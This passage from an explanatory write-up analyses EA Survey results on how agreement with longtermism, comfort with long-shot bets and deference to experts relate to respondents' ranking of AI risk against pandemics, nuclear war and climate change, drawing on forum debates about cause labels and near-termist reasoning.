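The gap comes only partly from beliefs about the far future. People who think the far future matters most tend to rate AI risk higher, but many respondents who rate AI risk highly don't hold that view. Willingness to back long shots predicts support for longtermist causes about as well as that view does.

### Agreement with longtermism since 2020

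In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with Rethink Priorities' statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. In 2022, 46% agreed with a different statement, which Moss has called rather strong.

A collapse in support is also unlikely because the share of highly engaged respondents grew, which should have raised agreement, and ratings of the main existential risks rose over the same period.

In 2022, answers peaked at mild agreement and mild disagreement, and only about 17% of respondents fell between the two. The 2024 answers also had two peaks, so few respondents may hold the average position, which was near the middle of the scale.

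Between 2022 and 2024, when the wording stayed the same, average agreement fell by about 0.1 on the five-point scale. One respondent in ten moving down one step would have the same effect.

AI risk's average rating rose over those two years while agreement with longtermism fell slightly, so growing longtermism is a poor explanation of the rise. If longtermism were driving the ratings, AI risk's should have fallen slightly too, as biosecurity's did.

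Developments in AI are a more likely cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while that year's survey was open, so nearly all the public excitement and alarm about chatbots came between the two waves. The survey reports don't test this explanation.

### Which beliefs go with support for AI risk

Longtermism could still explain why some respondents rate AI risk higher than others in the same year. In the comments under *EA Survey*, Moss reported a correlation of 0.457 between agreement with the statement and a respondent's longtermist score minus their near-termist score. Agreement therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance (0.457² ≈ 0.21) in how far respondents lean towards longtermist causes.

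If both measures followed a normal curve, about 65% of the more longtermist half of respondents would also be in the half that leans more towards longtermist causes, compared with 50% if there were no connection. The 65% estimate is only a rough guide because of the two peaks.

Moss considers 0.457 fairly strong for survey data, because both measures are noisy. People answer the same question somewhat differently from day to day, and this random variation weakens correlations. Statisticians can correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no noise. Nobody has reported the reliabilities here, but if they were 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 0.457 / √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.71, and agreement would account for half of the variance. The true link could therefore be much stronger than the published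 figure.

Respondents also rated their agreement with several other ideas. The percentages below are from 2022.

| Idea | Agreed | Disagreed | Ratings of AI risk among people who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very long-term future is the most important consideration | 46% | 37% | Higher |
| I'm comfortable supporting work with a low probability of a high impact | 66% | 19% | Higher |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral | 37% | 41% | Higher |
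| Most expected value in the future comes from digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% | Higher |
| Effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% | Lower (2024 result) |

A risk-neutral donor would be equally willing to save ten lives for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The finding about deference comes from Ballan, whose summary of the 2024 wave also confirms the four positive links.

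According to Moss, comfort with low-probability, high-impact work predicted the lean towards longtermist causes about as well as agreement with the longtermism statement did. People who accept one of these ideas also tend to accept the other. Correlations between the first four ideas in the table ranged from 0.21 to 0.47.

If longtermism and comfort with long shots each correlate at 0.457 with the lean, and at *r* with each other, together they account for 2 × 0.457² / (1 + *r*) of its variance, or between 28% and 35% for the reported range of *r*. Longtermism would then add 8 to 14 percentage points to what comfort with long shots predicts alone. Beliefs about the far future seem to matter in their own right, but less than the simple correlation suggests.

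Some of the link between accepting the four ideas and rating AI risk higher may come from involvement in the community. In 2022, highly engaged respondents were more likely to accept all four ideas and less likely to favour deference, even after accounting for age, gender and other characteristics. Highly engaged respondents also rate AI risk higher.

One commenter, Devon Fritz, argued that longtermist causes naturally have many supporters because most of the money for building the movement goes to longtermist work. Moss doubted that funding had such a simple effect. He guessed that much of the shift from near-termist to longtermist causes came from the support of the community's elites, which is partly separate from funding. If respondents adopted both longtermism and their cause priorities from the same admired people, the correlation between the two overstates how much the philosophy leads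 to the priorities.

### AI risk compared with pandemics and nuclear war

In both 2022 and 2024, the four ideas were much less closely related to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security than to ratings of AI risk. This is odd if concern for the far future explains the gap, because a pandemic that killed everyone would destroy humanity's future as completely as AI could.

One possible explanation is that near-termists have their own reasons to support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and nuclear powers have come close to war by accident. When both camps support a cause, beliefs about the far future won't predict who supports it. Longtermists may also think these dangers are less likely than AI to cause extinction. In that case, their priorities depend on both their beliefs about the far future and their estimates of each risk.

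Biosecurity also warrants caution because half of the 2022 respondents gave it the same rating, "near-top priority", and ratings that vary little are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

Attitudes to evidence may explain more of the gap. Pandemics have a long record, while the case for an AI catastrophe rests on forecasts and arguments about systems more capable than any yet built. People who are comfortable backing projects that are unlikely to succeed, and reluctant to defer to mainstream experts, should find that case easier to accept. The deference result fits this explanation, although respondents may disagree about who the mainstream experts on AI are.

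People who agree with the longtermism statement tend to rate climate change lower, even though today's emissions will affect people for centuries. Long-lasting effects alone are evidently not enough for them to prioritize a cause. But agreement with the four ideas is associated with higher ratings of "other longtermist causes", an item that names no particular risk. That would be hard to explain if respondents' views about the far future had no influence on their priorities.

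### Is "longtermist" the right name?

In the comments on the 2022 results, JWS objected to the labels, arguing that longtermism is a reason for choosing some causes over others and shouldn't be the name of a set of causes. Someone who cares only about people alive today could work on preventing nuclear war because of the record of near misses, and a longtermist could work on global poverty because economic growth compounds over generations. JWS worried that the labels would harden divisions within the movement and lead readers to draw conclusions that the numbers don't support.

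Moss agreed that people support these causes for different reasons, and pointed out that this was in the report's notes. He defended the labels because the causes in each group have something in common and because the terms were already widely used. He thought "existential risk" would be no better as a label, since the longtermist group in earlier surveys had also included broad longtermism.

JWS mentioned some alternative names for the two groups. Laura Duffy contrasts "Empirical EA" with "Reason-driven EA", and Ryan Briggs contrasts "bed-nets" (which protect people from malaria) with the "light-cone" (the part of the universe that our actions could ever affect). Duffy's terms are close to Moss's view. He told JWS that the difference between the groups probably has more to do with how people judge evidence than with their attitudes to the near or long term, but that he would ideally use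 names that don't imply any explanation.

The survey figures support only part of this. They show that comfort with long shots predicts people's priorities only about as well as longtermism does. That comfort could also reflect an attitude to risk, since two people might agree that a project has a 1% chance of success and still disagree about whether to fund it.

Moss also cited unpublished research on the general public, in which doubts about whether anyone can influence the far future mattered more than a lack of concern for future generations. In *Longtermism summary*, DM describes a small Rethink Priorities pilot that measured these two attitudes separately. "Presentism" is the view that people alive now should come before people who may live later, and "pessimistic ability" is the view that trying to influence the distant future is futile or likely to backfire.

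Presentism and pessimism about influencing the future both helped predict policy preferences, such as whether the government should spend more on schools and hospitals or on reducing threats that could destroy humanity. But the two attitudes were distinct, since respondents who scored high on presentism tended to agree with an explicit argument for helping people in need today, while pessimism had little relation to agreement.

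The EA Survey's longtermism statement, which concerns the impact of our actions on the far future, doesn't make this distinction. One person may disagree with it because they care more about people alive now. Another may care equally about future people but think nobody can predict what would help them. So even the 0.457 correlation doesn't isolate the effect of caring about the far future.

### Near-termist reasons for and against putting AI first

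Yarrow, the reader who questioned AI risk's longtermist label in 2025, thought that most people who expect dangerous AI within ten years have enough reason to worry without considering people born a century from now. Moss replied that agreement with the longtermism statement is strongly associated with prioritizing AI risk. This is evidence that concern about AI is related to longtermism, but Yarrow could still be right about a large share of the people who worry about AI.

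About 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority in 2024. Assuming 46% still agreed with the longtermism statement, as in 2022, another 24% of respondents must have rated AI risk that highly without agreeing, even if everyone who agreed did so too. At least roughly a third of AI risk's supporters would then not have agreed with the statement.

Some of that third may be moderate longtermists who found the statement too strong. But if 17% of respondents again neither agreed nor disagreed, at least 7% must have disagreed with the statement and still rated AI risk highly. The figure is probably larger, since some people who agree with longtermism surely give AI a lower rating.

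The writer Scott Alexander made a related argument in 2022, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He argued that advocates who talk about longtermism may end up debating whether anyone can predict how our actions will affect the year 30,000, while talking about existential risk will focus critics on whether everyone is likely to die soon. Moss reports that in Rethink Priorities' studies of how to present these ideas, "longtermism" was distinctively unpopular, while messages about AI safety did quite well. AI risk can evidently appeal to people who dislike the word "longtermism", but the studies are weak evidence of why effective altruists support work on it.

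Sanjay, who started the forum thread *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)*, argued that many philosophical objections to longtermism have nothing to do with AI, so people who expect an AI catastrophe should raise them as often as anyone else. Sanjay's impression was that they raise them less often.

The user Ardenlk suggested in a reply that fear of AI can lead to longtermism. Longtermism requires that people can affect the far future, and preventing extinction may be the only predictable way to do so. Extinction may also be easier to prevent if most of the danger comes from one near-term source, such as AI. This would produce the same correlation in the survey with cause and effect reversed. However, concern about AI has grown since 2022 while agreement with longtermism has slipped, which fits this explanation less well.

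Another reply shows how a near-termist might weigh AI against other causes, though it can't show how common such reasoning is. In it, just_a_dude, the near-termist who put the risk at 1% to 5%, considered the value of lowering the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9999%. Multiplying that one-in-a-million reduction by 8 billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths averted, without counting anyone not yet born.

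Just_a_dude still preferred other work, partly because they feared that most technical AI safety work also speeds up AI. To illustrate with invented odds, if a project had a two-in-three chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a one-in-three chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit would fall from 8,000 deaths averted to 8,000 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 2,700. Just_a_dude also wanted to put the poor first, and would consider their life wasted if they spent their career on something that turned out to be useless.

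A longtermist may share the doubts about safety work but also counts the people who will live in the future. If there will be a thousand of them for every person alive today (another invented figure), preventing extinction is worth about a thousand times as much as it would be if only people alive today counted. Just_a_dude accepted that a 1% to 5% risk would be reason enough for a longtermist to work on AI safety. Another user in the same discussion, RomanHauksson, took the arguments for longtermism seriously and thought the risk, which RomanHauksson put at 2%, was high enough to justify working on alignment.
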